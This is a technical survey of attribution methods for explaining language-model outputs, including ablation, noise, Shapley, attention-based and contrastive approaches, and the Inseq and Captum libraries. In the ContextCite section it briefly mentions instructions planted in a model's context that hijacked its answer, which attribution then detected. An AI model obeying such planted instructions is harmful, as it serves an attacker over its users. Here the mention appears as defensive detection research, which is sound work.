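The weights in $\hat{w}$ are the attribution scores. The function $\pi$ sets how much each ablation counts, usually favouring those close to the original text, and $R$ penalises large or numerous weights. By default, LIME uses thousands of ablations regardless of input length, which can be prohibitive with a large language model.

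A linear model assumes that the effects of the units add up, and redundant sentences violate this assumption. Fitting a linear model with a constant term to all four combinations of the two Oslo sentences gives each sentence a weight of 0.4 and a constant of 0.2. The model then predicts probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 for zero, one and two sentences, but the true values are 0, 0.8 and 0.8. The weights match the Shapley values here, but every prediction is off by 0.2. Errors like these are useful because they show that units interact.

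The regression's weights also depend on which ablations are used. If every ablation removes only one sentence, the probability is 0.8 each time, and the regression gives both sentences a weight of 0, just as leave-one-out does. A method can detect redundancy only if some of its ablations remove both copies together.

### Deleting, masking or replacing

Deleting "Oslo" from "Ben lives in Oslo." leaves "Ben lives in.", which is ungrammatical, and shifts every later token. Such inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, so part of the score may reflect the effect of unusual text on the model. Deleting a whole sentence usually keeps the rest grammatical, though it can remove the noun that a later pronoun refers to.

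Masking a token keeps the other tokens in position. The tester can replace it with a placeholder, set its embedding to zero or block all attention to it. Placeholders and zero embeddings are unusual inputs for most language models. Blocking attention inserts nothing, but it requires access to the model's internals.

Plausible replacement keeps the text natural by substituting another likely word, such as "Bergen" for "Oslo". Unlike deletion, it measures the word's effect relative to a likely alternative. The substitution removes evidence for "Oslo" and adds evidence for a rival answer, so the probability may fall further than it would after deletion. If the rest of the text makes "Oslo" the obvious word, the replacement may be "Oslo" again, which gives a score of zero.

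ReAGent relies on replacement. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, use RoBERTa, an older model trained to fill in gaps in text, to propose the new words. The method starts with random scores and repeats these steps:

1. Pick 30% of the input tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's suggestions.
2. Measure how far the probability of the target token falls. Call the drop $\Delta p$.
3. Add $\log\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ to the scores of the replaced tokens and subtract it from the scores of all others.
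4. Stop once the model still has the target token among its top three predictions after RoBERTa has replaced the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores.

A drop of 0.5, for example, adds 1.10 to the score of each replaced token and subtracts 1.10 from the scores of the others. Over many rounds, tokens whose replacement hurts the prediction build up high scores. A softmax turns the totals into positive shares that sum to 1, so ReAGent does not identify tokens that oppose the output. ReAGent took 108 to 364 rounds on average on six GPT and OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. Zhao and Shan average three runs, and the whole procedure explains only one generated token.

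ReAGent had the best result in 17 of 18 comparisons that averaged over tasks or models. However, the comparisons used two tests built the same way, and Huang and Chan found one of them, the masking test Soft-NC, to be flawed. In a separate test on GPT-2 where the decisive word was known, the tokens ReAGent selected included that word in 93% of cases, compared with 100% for one gradient method.

Zhao and Shan also tried replacing tokens with random words from the vocabulary. This took 3,126 to 4,878 rounds, but scored higher on Soft-NC for all six models. The experiment suggests that plausible replacements save time, but does not show whether they make the scores more faithful.

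### Noise instead of removal

Noiser avoids removing tokens altogether. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, add random noise to one token's embedding and search for the largest amount that leaves the model's prediction unchanged. They repeat the search for every token and take the smallest of these limits, $k_{\min}$. Then they add noise of that size to each token in turn. With $n$ as a random vector, the score is the resulting fall in the probability of the predicted token:

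$$s_i = p(x) - p\big(x \text{ with } e_i + k_{\min}\,n\big)$$

The most sensitive token sets the noise limit, so the noise is small enough to preserve the prediction when added to any other token. The search takes ten steps per token and the final measurement uses ten noise vectors, so Noiser needs at least 20 model calls per input token. It also needs access to the embeddings, which a text-only interface does not offer.

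On six models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, Noiser scored higher than nine other methods on all three datasets. Scores were the sum of Soft-NC and its companion test, so the same doubts apply as for ReAGent. Some of the results also suggest a copying error, because on one dataset, eight of the nine other methods have scores for the 2-billion and 9-billion Gemma models that agree to four decimal places. On another dataset, skipping the search and scaling the noise by its expected length did almost as well, averaging 1.72 against 1.81 with the search.

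Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also propose a measure called answerability. They give the top-scored half of the words in a prompt to a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, which has to guess what the first model wrote. For the prompt "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", the expected answer is "basketball". The answerability rate is the share of prompts for which the second model guesses correctly. The answerability score adds up the attribution scores of the selected words for those prompts, so it is also higher for methods that concentrate their scores on few words.

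Simple occlusion had the highest rate, at 51% against 45% for Noiser, while Noiser had the highest score, at 0.44 against 0.36. Neither number measures what the first model relied on, because the judge can complete the sentence from its own knowledge of basketball, whichever words the first model used. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues therefore describe answerability as a measure of plausibility, a substitute for asking people.

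### Averaging over every possible word

One replacement word may be a lucky or unlucky choice. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over the entire vocabulary instead. For a prompt $p$, a response $r$ and the token at position $i$, their score is

$$A_i = \log\frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} P(r \mid p_{i\to t})\,B_i(t)}$$

Here $p_{i\to t}$ is the prompt with token $t$ at position $i$, and $B_i(t)$ is the probability of finding $t$ there given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts only from left to right, so this probability has to come from Bayes' rule:

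$$B_i(t) \propto P(t \mid p_{<i})\;P(p_{>i} \mid p_{<i}, t)$$

In words, a candidate counts for more if it fits the text before it and also makes the text after it likely.

Suppose the model answers "Oslo" with probability 0.8 if the prompt places Ben in Oslo, and 0.02 if it names any other city. If "Oslo" has only a 10% chance of appearing at that position given the rest of the prompt, the average probability of that answer is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.098, and the score is log(0.8/0.098) = 2.1. If another sentence makes "Oslo" 95% likely there, the average rises to 0.761 and the score falls to 0.05. As with leave-one-out, a word that the rest of the text already implies scores close to zero.

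A negative score means that the response would be more likely, on average, with another word in that position. Llama-3.2-1B gave a muddled reply to a prompt that labelled its text "Passage" and its question "Question". The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the model favoured a token from the word "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered coherently.

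The method has no settings to tune, but it takes a great deal of computation. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a 30-token prompt requires about 1.5 million evaluations. Shilpika and colleagues suggest limiting the sum to the most likely candidates, but they have not yet tested this. They compared the method with five others, including LIME, occlusion and ReAGent, on six small models, and report that it performed better or close to as well in most cases. They used only seven prompts, which is too few to establish a ranking.

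### Fewer calls for long contexts

ContextCite cuts the cost by scoring sentences instead of tokens and by assuming that only a few of them matter. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues delete a random half of the sentences, on average, and compute the probability $f(v)$ that the model would still give its original statement. The vector $v$ records which sentences remain. After $n$ such ablations, they fit

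$$\hat{w},\hat{b} = \arg\min_{w,b}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{f(v_j)}{1-f(v_j)} - w^\top v_j - b\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

The logarithm of the odds replaces the probability because a linear model can predict values below 0 or above 1, which are not valid probabilities. The last term is the LASSO penalty, which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, so the method can estimate more weights than it has ablations. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for nearly all the variation, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

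ContextCite removes each sentence half of the time, so two redundant sentences are both missing in about a quarter of the ablations, which lets ContextCite credit both. But its scores describe how the model behaves when much of the context is missing, which may differ from the effect of removing one sentence from the full text.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues tested ContextCite on two question-answering datasets and one summarisation dataset, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They measured how far the statement's probability fell without the top-scored sentences and how well the scores predicted the effects of random ablations. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradient norms and text similarity. Average attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. When they planted instructions in the context that hijacked the model's answer, ContextCite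 ranked the planted text first in more than 95% of cases.

MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, works even when the model returns only text. Without probabilities, there is no obvious number to explain, so MExGen has the model write a new answer after each ablation and measures how similar it is to the original. It can compare the two answers' embeddings or use a second model's estimate of whether one answer implies the other. These measures are less precise than a probability. If an ablation lowers the probability of an answer from 0.95 to 0.55 and the model still writes the same words, the score is zero. The similarity can also fall when only the wording changes.

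To handle long inputs, MExGen scores whole sentences first, then splits the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores again. Its version of LIME, called C-LIME, uses 5 or 10 ablations per unit. For an article with 40 sentences and 800 words, at 5 ablations per unit, the first round would take 200 model calls. Splitting the top three sentences into eight phrases each would leave 61 units, which would require another 305 calls. Scoring every word from the start would take 4,000.

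These shortcuts make redundancy harder to find. C-LIME removes only a few units at a time to stay close to the original text. If it removes at most two of the 40 sentences, there are 780 possible pairs, and 200 ablations will usually miss any given pair. The preprint of the same title by Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) also describes a local form of Shapley values that removes units only together with their neighbours. With this method, two copies of a fact at opposite ends of a document would both score zero, as with leave-one-out.

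In tests on summaries and answers, MExGen found influential text more reliably than existing versions of LIME and SHAP, a family of Shapley approximations. It also did better than asking a model to rank the important parts, even one as strong as DeepSeek-V3. Some of the text-only measures gave scores close to those based on probabilities, which suggests that the precision lost by using only text is often tolerable.

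### Shapley values from a stand-in model

TokenShapley computes exact Shapley values quickly, but for a nearest-neighbour model instead of the language model. Xiao and colleagues store every token of the context with an embedding of the words before it. To explain a generated token, they embed the question and the answer so far, then look up the stored entries with the most similar preceding text. These neighbours vote on the next token. This voting scheme is simple enough that they can compute its Shapley values without going through all the subsets, in time that grows at most with the square of the context length.

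The language model never runs on an altered context, so the scores describe the lookup and do not directly measure what the model relied on. Under the voting scheme, a context token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the generated token. For the answer "Oslo", the word "Oslo" in the context can get a positive score, but "Ben" cannot, although the model needs "Ben" to choose the right sentence.

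TokenShapley is suited to finding the source of a copied name or number. With Llama 3, it picked the right passage 92.5% of the time on a dataset where people had marked which passage each short answer came from, compared with 83.9% for a method that compares the model's internal vectors. Xiao and colleagues tested influence by removing the top-scored sentences from news articles. The log-probability of Llama's summaries fell by 1.01 when they removed the sentences TokenShapley scored highest, and by 1.38 when they used scores from ContextCite with 64 ablations. TokenShapley is therefore better supported as a way to find matching text than as a measure of influence.

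### AT2: learning which attention heads to trust

The methods above start from scratch for every new answer. AT2, from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, runs its ablations once for each model and uses them to learn how to score input tokens from that model's attention weights. It can then score the tokens for new answers without further ablations.

The idea relies on attention heads attending to different tokens. In one example, a model read a report of an American football game and had to find the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three field goal distances, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while two other heads attended to unrelated parts of the report. Averaging all the heads mixes attention to the relevant distances with attention to unrelated text.

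AT2 gives each head its own coefficient. Let $a_{\ell h}(i)$ be the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to source $i$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. If a source has several tokens, their attention weights are added. The score is

$$s_i = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(i)$$

Suppose one attention head assigns a weight of 0.6 to "Oslo" and 0.1 to "Porto", while a second assigns 0.1 and 0.7. A plain average gives "Oslo" 0.35 and "Porto" 0.40, which ranks the wrong city first. Weighting the heads by coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 instead gives "Oslo" 0.55 and "Porto" 0.16.

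The coefficients come from a training procedure:

1. Collect 2,000 example prompts with the model's answers, and record the attention weights.
2. For each example, draw 32 random ablations that each block attention to about half of the tokens, and record the log-odds of the original answer.
3. Predict the effect of each ablation by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain.
4. Adjust the coefficients until these predictions correlate as strongly as possible with the recorded results.

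ContextCite fits one weight per sentence, so its weights can't be reused on another text. AT2 instead fits one coefficient per attention head, which can be reused because a head that attends to relevant words in one text tends to do so in others. Llama 3.1 8B needs only 1,024 coefficients. Those learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

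Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. After that, it only has to combine the attention weights from the run that produced the answer. Some fast implementations of attention do not store these weights, but even when AT2 has to recompute them, it takes less than half the time of one forward pass and an eighth of the time of one backward pass. ContextCite needs at least 32 forward passes for each statement, so it takes less total compute for a few hundred statements, while AT2 takes less after about 2,000.

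On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as linear models fitted separately to each answer using many ablations. It clearly beat gradient norms and average attention, including on Phi, where average attention did poorly. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry also used the scores to remove irrelevant passages before the model answered again. On questions that require two passages, removing passages this way improved the answers more than choosing passages with 32 ablations per question. They applied the same method to the intermediate reasoning of a DeepSeek model.

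The comparisons measure how well AT2 predicts the effects of ablations, which is also what it is trained to do. They show that attention weights can approximate ablation results, so AT2's scores share any flaws of ablation as a measure of influence. AT2 also uses the same coefficient for each attention head on every input. If a head usually attends to the evidence but attends to something irrelevant in a particular text, AT2 still gives it the usual weight, and only a new ablation would reveal the error.

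## What exactly is being explained when the output is a whole text?

A language model that writes a 200-token answer makes 200 predictions, and someone who asks why it wrote the answer could mean any one of them or all of them together. Nguyen argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the user has settled five things, which together form an Attribution Contract:

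- the score, which is the model quantity to explain, such as a logit or a log-probability
- the conditioning, which is whatever stays fixed during attribution
- the output, such as one token or the whole answer
- the process by which the model generates text, such as left to right
- the eligible features, which are the tokens that can receive an attribution score.

The target of the explanation is the score and the output together. When a token is held fixed, the model still receives it as input, but an ablation method never removes it, and Integrated Gradients keeps its embedding at the real value along the whole path from the baseline.

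For models that write from left to right, Nguyen describes three settings. They look like this for the earlier translation of "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir":

| Setting | Target | Fixed tokens | Eligible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | Log-probability of "noir" | None | The prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-conditioned | Log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | The prompt |
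| Span-level | Log-probability of the whole French sentence | The French sentence | The prompt |

The span-level target is a sum of log-probabilities, so with Integrated Gradients a prompt word's score for the sentence is the sum of its scores for the individual French words. In an invented example, "dog" scores 3.0 for "chien" and 0.2 for "noir", "black" scores 0.1 and 2.5 for the same two words, and both score zero for the rest. "Dog" ranks first for the sentence, with 3.2 against 2.6, although "black" ranks first for "noir". A prompt word that makes one part of an answer more likely and another part less likely can score near zero overall.

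Masked diffusion language models start from a fully masked text and fill in positions over many rounds, rather than writing from left to right. A user might instead ask which round fixed "Paris" as the capital of France in the output.

### The self-attribution fallacy

Nguyen gives the example of a model that summarises a document and includes a fact the document does not contain. To find out why, an analyst computes attribution scores for the invented word over all the preceding text, including the document and the summary so far. The summary's earlier words get most of the score and the document gets little, so the analyst concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error.

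Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. The scores correctly show which tokens helped predict the next one, but the analyst wanted to know which part of the document led to the invented fact. Finding that requires holding the partial summary fixed and scoring only the document. The choice of which text to score affects the repair, because high scores on the summary point to a problem in how the model continues its own text, while high scores on a passage point to something in the source.

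Holding the summary fixed leaves out indirect influence. Suppose a document mentions a company's office in Lyon, and the model writes "the French company, based in Paris". "Lyon" led to "French", which led to "Paris". With "French" fixed, "Lyon" may score close to zero for "Paris", even though the model would not have made the mistake without it. A low score in the prompt-conditioned setting therefore does not rule out the document's influence either. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats prompt tokens and generated tokens as two separate sets of inputs, which makes it possible to trace influence from the prompt through the generated tokens.

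### How much the choices change the scores

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model. The model answered 120 questions from the Natural Questions Open dataset in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen explained the logit of each generated token with Integrated Gradients, using all-zero embeddings as the baseline.

When every token was eligible, the generated prefix received 29% of the total score, counting negative scores as positive, while the question received 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the start-of-text marker, which also attracts attention weights. The prefix received slightly more than the question even though the answers were very short. It probably matters more in longer texts. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) reports that the prompt dominates attribution for early and middle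 tokens, while the generated text's share grows steadily.

Next, Nguyen held the prefix fixed and compared the two rankings of the prompt tokens. Their rank correlation was 0.63, where 1 means identical order, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same. It may seem odd that excluding the prefix reorders the prompt, but a small example shows how this can happen. Let $a$ and $b$ stand for prompt tokens and $c$ for the prefix, all with the value 1 and a baseline of 0, and let the target be

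$$f = ac + 0.7b$$

When all three tokens can receive attribution, Integrated Gradients splits the product $ac$ equally, so $a$ gets 0.5 and $b$ gets 0.7. When $c$ is fixed at 1, $a$ gets the whole product, 1, and $b$ still gets 0.7. The two prompt tokens swap ranks, although neither the model nor the text has changed.

Changing the score while keeping the same output token had a similar effect:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five |
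|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

A higher probability always means a higher log-probability, so it would be natural to expect these two to give the same ranking. Their gradients explain why they don't. If $z_v$ is the logit of vocabulary token $v$ and $p_v$ its probability, then for the generated token $y$

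$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v, \qquad \nabla p_y = p_y\,\nabla \log p_y$$

The sum in the first equation separates the log-probability from the logit. An input token that raises every logit equally has a positive attribution for the logit of $y$ but zero attribution for its log-probability. In the second equation, the factor $p_y$ is the same for all input tokens at any one point, so plain gradients would rank the tokens identically for the probability and the log-probability. Integrated Gradients averages over a path on which $p_y$ changes, and the probability target gives more weight to the parts of the path where the model already assigns $y$ a high probability.

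These results come from one attribution method, short answers and a model that uses 1.3 billion parameters per token. Integrated Gradients is also numerically unstable on this model, so some of the disagreement between rankings may be noise. Still, two methods that explain different things can disagree even if both are correct. For example, ContextCite attributes a whole statement to sources in the prompt, while many other methods explain a single next token and can score the prefix.

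### Scoring a whole answer

When the output is a whole answer, the user also has to choose how to measure the effect of changing the input. One option is to compute the original answer's new probability. The other, which MExGen can do, is to generate a new answer and compare it with the original. Nguyen points out that these measure different things, and that a test of span-level scores should use the original answer's probability.

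Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the average log-probability of the original output with similarity measures as targets for explaining summaries and answers to questions. Log-probability ranked parts of the input differently from the similarity measures. In removal tests on summaries, a target usually did best when the test used the same measure, but log-probability did well whichever measure the test used. They therefore recommend log-probability when the model's probabilities are available.

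In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, however, significantly more people thought a similarity measure called BERTScore explained the summaries better than log-probability did. They saw only highlighted text and could not check what the model had relied on, so the survey measured plausibility.

The target can also be a property of the whole prediction, such as the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues had Llama-3.2 continue a chaotic series of two-digit numbers and scored how much each earlier number affected its confidence. Scores were high for stretches that resembled the most recent one. For a random walk, which has no recurring patterns, they were high mainly for recent numbers.

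### Why switching experts breaks completeness

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. As Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, explain, each layer has 64 small subnetworks called experts, and a router picks 8 of them for every token. If $r(x)$ contains the router's scores and $E_i$ is expert $i$, the experts' combined output is

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } 8} \mathrm{softmax}(r(x))_i\; E_i(x)$$

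A tiny change in $x$ can replace one of the top 8 experts with another that computes something different, which makes the output jump and breaks completeness. Suppose that along the path from the baseline to the real input, the target rises smoothly by 2 and also jumps by 1 when the router swaps an expert. The target changes by 3, but the gradients account for only 2, no matter how many points on the path are sampled.

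Nguyen measured this gap, called the residual, as a percentage of the target's actual change for 60 of the questions. The median was 56% with 20 points on the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Nguyen also froze the routing, so that at every point on the path the model used the experts selected for the real input, though their weights could still vary. The median residual fell to 37% with 50 points and 17% with 200. With 50 points, freezing the routing reduced the residual for all 60 questions.

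Expert switching therefore causes most, but not all, of the gap. Two other mixture-of-experts models behaved similarly in small trials. Freezing also changes what the scores explain, since they now describe a network that, unlike the real model, uses the same experts for every input.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, found the same problem in two newer models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They replaced experts instead of input tokens and used derivatives to predict how much this would shift the model's preference between two answers. On Qwen3.6, increasing the number of sample points from 5 to 20 left the average error at 0.057. Fixing the choice of experts in later layers cut the error from 0.055 to 0.0002, while the effects of replacing experts stayed almost as large.

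A ranking can be useful even when the residual is large. Nguyen removed the top-ranked tokens from OLMoE's input and found that the Integrated Gradients ranking did better than random orderings for 91% of the generated tokens. When Nguyen started without the tokens and added them back in ranked order, the ranking did better for 78%. The correlation between the residual and the margin over random was only −0.26 for removal and −0.22 for adding back. Random order is a weak baseline, but these results suggest that completeness is a poor guide to whether a ranking finds influential tokens.

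### Why this word and not another?

Predicting a word involves several decisions at once, including its part of speech, its grammatical form and its meaning. An ordinary score mixes the evidence for all of them. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, separate them by asking why the model preferred the target word $y$ to a named alternative $y'$, called the foil. The number to explain becomes the difference between their logits:

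$$F = z_y - z_{y'}$$

In their main example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the preceding word, here "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing" but does not explain the choice of verb. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" scores highly, because dogs typically bark. With "walking" as the foil, "stop" scores highly, because people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

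For gradient times input, a token's contrastive score is its score for the target word minus its score for the foil. In an invented example, "from" scores 2.0 for the target "barking" and 1.9 for the foil "crying", so its contrastive score is 0.1. The token "dog" scores 0.8 and −0.3, so its contrastive score is 1.1.

The foil can also reveal evidence in the generated prefix. Yin and Neubig's translation model rendered "You cannot bring your dog here" into French with the formal "votre" for "your". Without a foil, the scores highlighted only English words. With the informal "ton" as the foil, they also highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", formal French words the model had already generated. Scoring only the English sentence would not have shown why the model chose the formal word.

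Yin and Neubig tested the method on sentences in which a grammatical rule identifies the decisive word. They averaged one divided by that word's rank across the sentences, so 1 is perfect. For GPT-2 with gradient times input, naming a foil raised the average from 0.37 to 0.63 when a verb had to agree with a subject several words earlier. The average fell from 0.98 to 0.60 when a noun had to agree with a "this" or "these" directly before it. The ordinary method tends to rank the preceding word highly, and in those sentences the preceding word was the decisive one.

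They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version, so naming a foil helped slightly.

Foils matter less when there are few possible outputs. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) found that contrastive and ordinary explanations of film review classifiers were almost identical, with an agreement of 0.99. A review is either positive or negative, so explaining one label already contrasts it with the other. With five medical professions as labels, both kinds of explanation still matched human annotations about equally well.

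The choice of attribution method still matters after a foil is named. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-2 had to choose between "has" and "have". Contrastive gradients and contrastive ablation gave different results, and neither singled out the subject, "report". Another method, which adds up each token's contribution to the logit difference across layers, did single it out. This method also matched the grammatical evidence better across the paper's datasets.

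Finding a suitable foil can be the hardest step. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on four benchmarks. They looked for the first wrong token and for an alternative token that would have led toward a correct answer. Depending on the benchmark, they found a usable pair for only 17–41% of the failures.

For those pairs, the scores often suggested a cause. One model used a comma although the prompt had forbidden commas. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in that model's scores, but it clearly did in a larger model's. On three of the benchmarks, Tan and colleagues judged the input scores alone enough to identify the problem in most cases. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained, such as a wrong digit after "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4", where the mistake probably lies in the model's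 arithmetic rather than in which words it drew on.

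## Which tools compute these scores, and what access do they need?

Most people compute attribution scores with an existing library, so its defaults often determine what the scores explain. Inseq and Captum, both free Python libraries, offer a wide range of methods for generated text. Their gradient methods need the model's weights. Companies do not release the weights of closed models, so users of those models have to work from token probabilities or from text alone.

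### Inseq

Inseq works with most text-generating models in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running open models (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, *Inseq*, 2023). These include GPT-style models and translation models with a separate encoder for the source sentence. Inseq offers gradient norms, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and its variants, attention weights, occlusion and LIME. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues later added ReAGent and value zeroing, which sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the model's internal vectors change (*Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit*, 2024).

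In Inseq, the user loads a model with an attribution method and passes a prompt to the `attribute` function. The model generates an answer, and for each token in it, Inseq scores the tokens that came before. The user can also supply an answer to see which parts of the prompt would have supported text the model did not write. To save time, Inseq can attribute only part of the answer.

For translation models, Inseq has an option that controls whether the generated prefix receives scores. For GPT-style models, the prefix always receives scores, according to Inseq's documentation. With Integrated Gradients, deleting the prefix's scores afterwards is not equivalent to holding the prefix fixed.

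Inseq's step functions are numbers it can calculate for each generated token, including the token's probability, the entropy of the prediction (how evenly the probability is spread over the vocabulary) and the difference in probability between the token and a foil. Any of them can also serve as the attribution target. In one example from the documentation, a model translates "I said hi to the manager" into Italian, and the user asks why it chose the masculine "il manager" over "la manager". Such comparisons need the two texts to line up token by token. Newer versions of Inseq can align texts of different lengths, but it is still unclear how to compare words that split into different numbers of tokens.

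The command `attribute-context` runs PECoRe, the method that finds context-sensitive tokens and the parts of the context that influence them. In an example from Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, GPT-2 continues "George was sick yesterday. His colleagues asked him to come" with "to the hospital". The command flags "hospital" as dependent on the first sentence and traces it to "sick".

In a demonstration from the 2024 paper, a small StableLM model was given Wikipedia passages to answer a question, but nothing in them was salient for the answer itself. Sarti and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised the answer. They asked again without the passages, and the model still answered correctly.

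Inseq can also run models with their weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory. With 8-bit weights, attributing text from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 took less than 6 GB of graphics memory. Sarti and colleagues found little difference from full precision, but only in a small manual check.

Gitpedia lists version 0.7.0, from February 2026, as the latest release of Inseq.

### Gender bias and factual recall

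Sarti and colleagues demonstrated Inseq with two studies in their 2023 paper. In the first, they put 49 occupations into the Turkish sentence "O bir …" ("He/She is a …") and had a model translate it into English. The pronoun "o" can mean "he", "she" or "it", and the model translated it as "she" for only five of the occupations.

They then compared the attribution scores with US labour statistics, using a rank correlation where 0 means no relation. The occupation word's score for the pronoun correlated with how far the occupation was from an equal gender split at 0.25 for gradient norms, 0.22 for gradient times input, and a non-significant 0.09 for Integrated Gradients. The difference in probability between "She" and "He" as the translation correlated more strongly with the share of women in the occupation, at 0.44 in absolute value. The clearest evidence of bias therefore came from the probabilities,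 which can be read without an attribution method.

Attribution was more informative in a single example. Given "The teacher loses her job" to translate into Dutch, a model translated "her" as "zijn" ("his"). The English word "teacher" received a score of 0.03 for this pronoun, while "leraar" ("male teacher"), which the model had already written, received 0.13. When Sarti and colleagues substituted the neutral "leerkracht" and the correct pronoun "haar", the Dutch noun's score for the pronoun rose by 0.18. This suggests that the model's earlier choice of a masculine noun contributed to the error.

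The second study looked for the layers where GPT-2 recalls facts. Previous researchers had corrupted the subject of a statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored the model's internal values piece by piece to see which ones brought back "Paris". Sarti and colleagues instead multiplied each layer's values by the gradients of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, such as "Rome". Averaged over 1,000 statements, the results closely matched the previous ones, including a peak in the earlier layers at the last token of the subject. This supports using gradients to locate important layers, but doesn't test whether they find the right input tokens.

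Sarti and colleagues advise against using Inseq's explanations in high-risk or user-facing settings, and ask users to check the results case by case.

### Captum

Captum is a general library for explaining PyTorch models. Its developers at Meta added an interface for language models in version 0.7. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes this interface, which supports gradient methods but focuses on ablation and lets users decide what counts as a feature.

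The main example uses the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The user turns it into a template with gaps for the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun, and gives each gap a baseline, such as "Seattle" for the city. Replacing the whole city name keeps the sentence natural, whereas replacing only the token "Palm" would produce a town that does not exist. The user can also group related features, such as city and state, or sample replacements from a list.

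Captum can score input tokens for either the model's own continuation or a text the user supplies. For the supplied text "playing golf, hiking, and cooking", sampled Shapley values gave "Dave" a score of 0.47 for golfing and −0.45 for cooking. "His" also scored positive for golfing and negative for cooking. "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golfing. These scores are presumably changes in log-probability, Captum's default target, because a change in probability cannot exceed 1.

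Miglani and colleagues also measured how four example reviews in a prompt affected how likely a model was to label a new film review "Positive". All four made that label less likely, and a positive review caused the largest drop. They called this surprising but did not explain it.

According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, LIME and KernelSHAP (a sampling method for Shapley values) can explain only the output as a whole, not its individual tokens. Captum's current release is 0.9.0. The developers have retired its visual interface, Captum Insights (Captum, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*).

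### More specialised packages

The SHAP library estimates Shapley values for many kinds of model. For text, it usually removes neighbouring tokens in groups to make fewer model calls. TreeSHAP, its fast and exact algorithm, works only for models built from decision trees. The ContextCite and AT2 packages implement the methods of the same names.

### Defaults that change the scores

Inseq's default target is the probability of each generated token, while Captum's is the log-probability. Nguyen's results on OLMoE showed that these two targets can produce quite different rankings of the same tokens with Integrated Gradients.

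The tools also use different baselines. Inseq's occlusion replaces a token's embedding with that of a placeholder for unknown words, while Captum's templates use replacements the user chooses. The two tools can therefore give the same word different scores even with the same target.

Inseq gives each token a single score by taking the length of its vector of scores across embedding dimensions, then scales these lengths so that they sum to one for each generated token. The release notes cite evidence that lengths are more faithful on transformers, but taking the length removes the sign, even from Integrated Gradients scores. Suppose "Oslo" has scores of 2.0 and 1.0 in two dimensions, and "Porto" has −2.0 and −1.5. Their sums are 3.0 and −3.5, so "Porto" counts against the answer. Inseq's default gives them 0.47 and 0.53, which makes "Porto" look like the main support.

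Dividing by the total also hides how much the input mattered. Vector lengths of 2 and 1 become 0.67 and 0.33, and so do lengths of 0.02 and 0.01.

Another choice is how to combine the scores of a word split into several tokens. If a word's three tokens score 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, their sum of 0.5 is higher than a single-token word's score of 0.3, but their average and maximum are lower.

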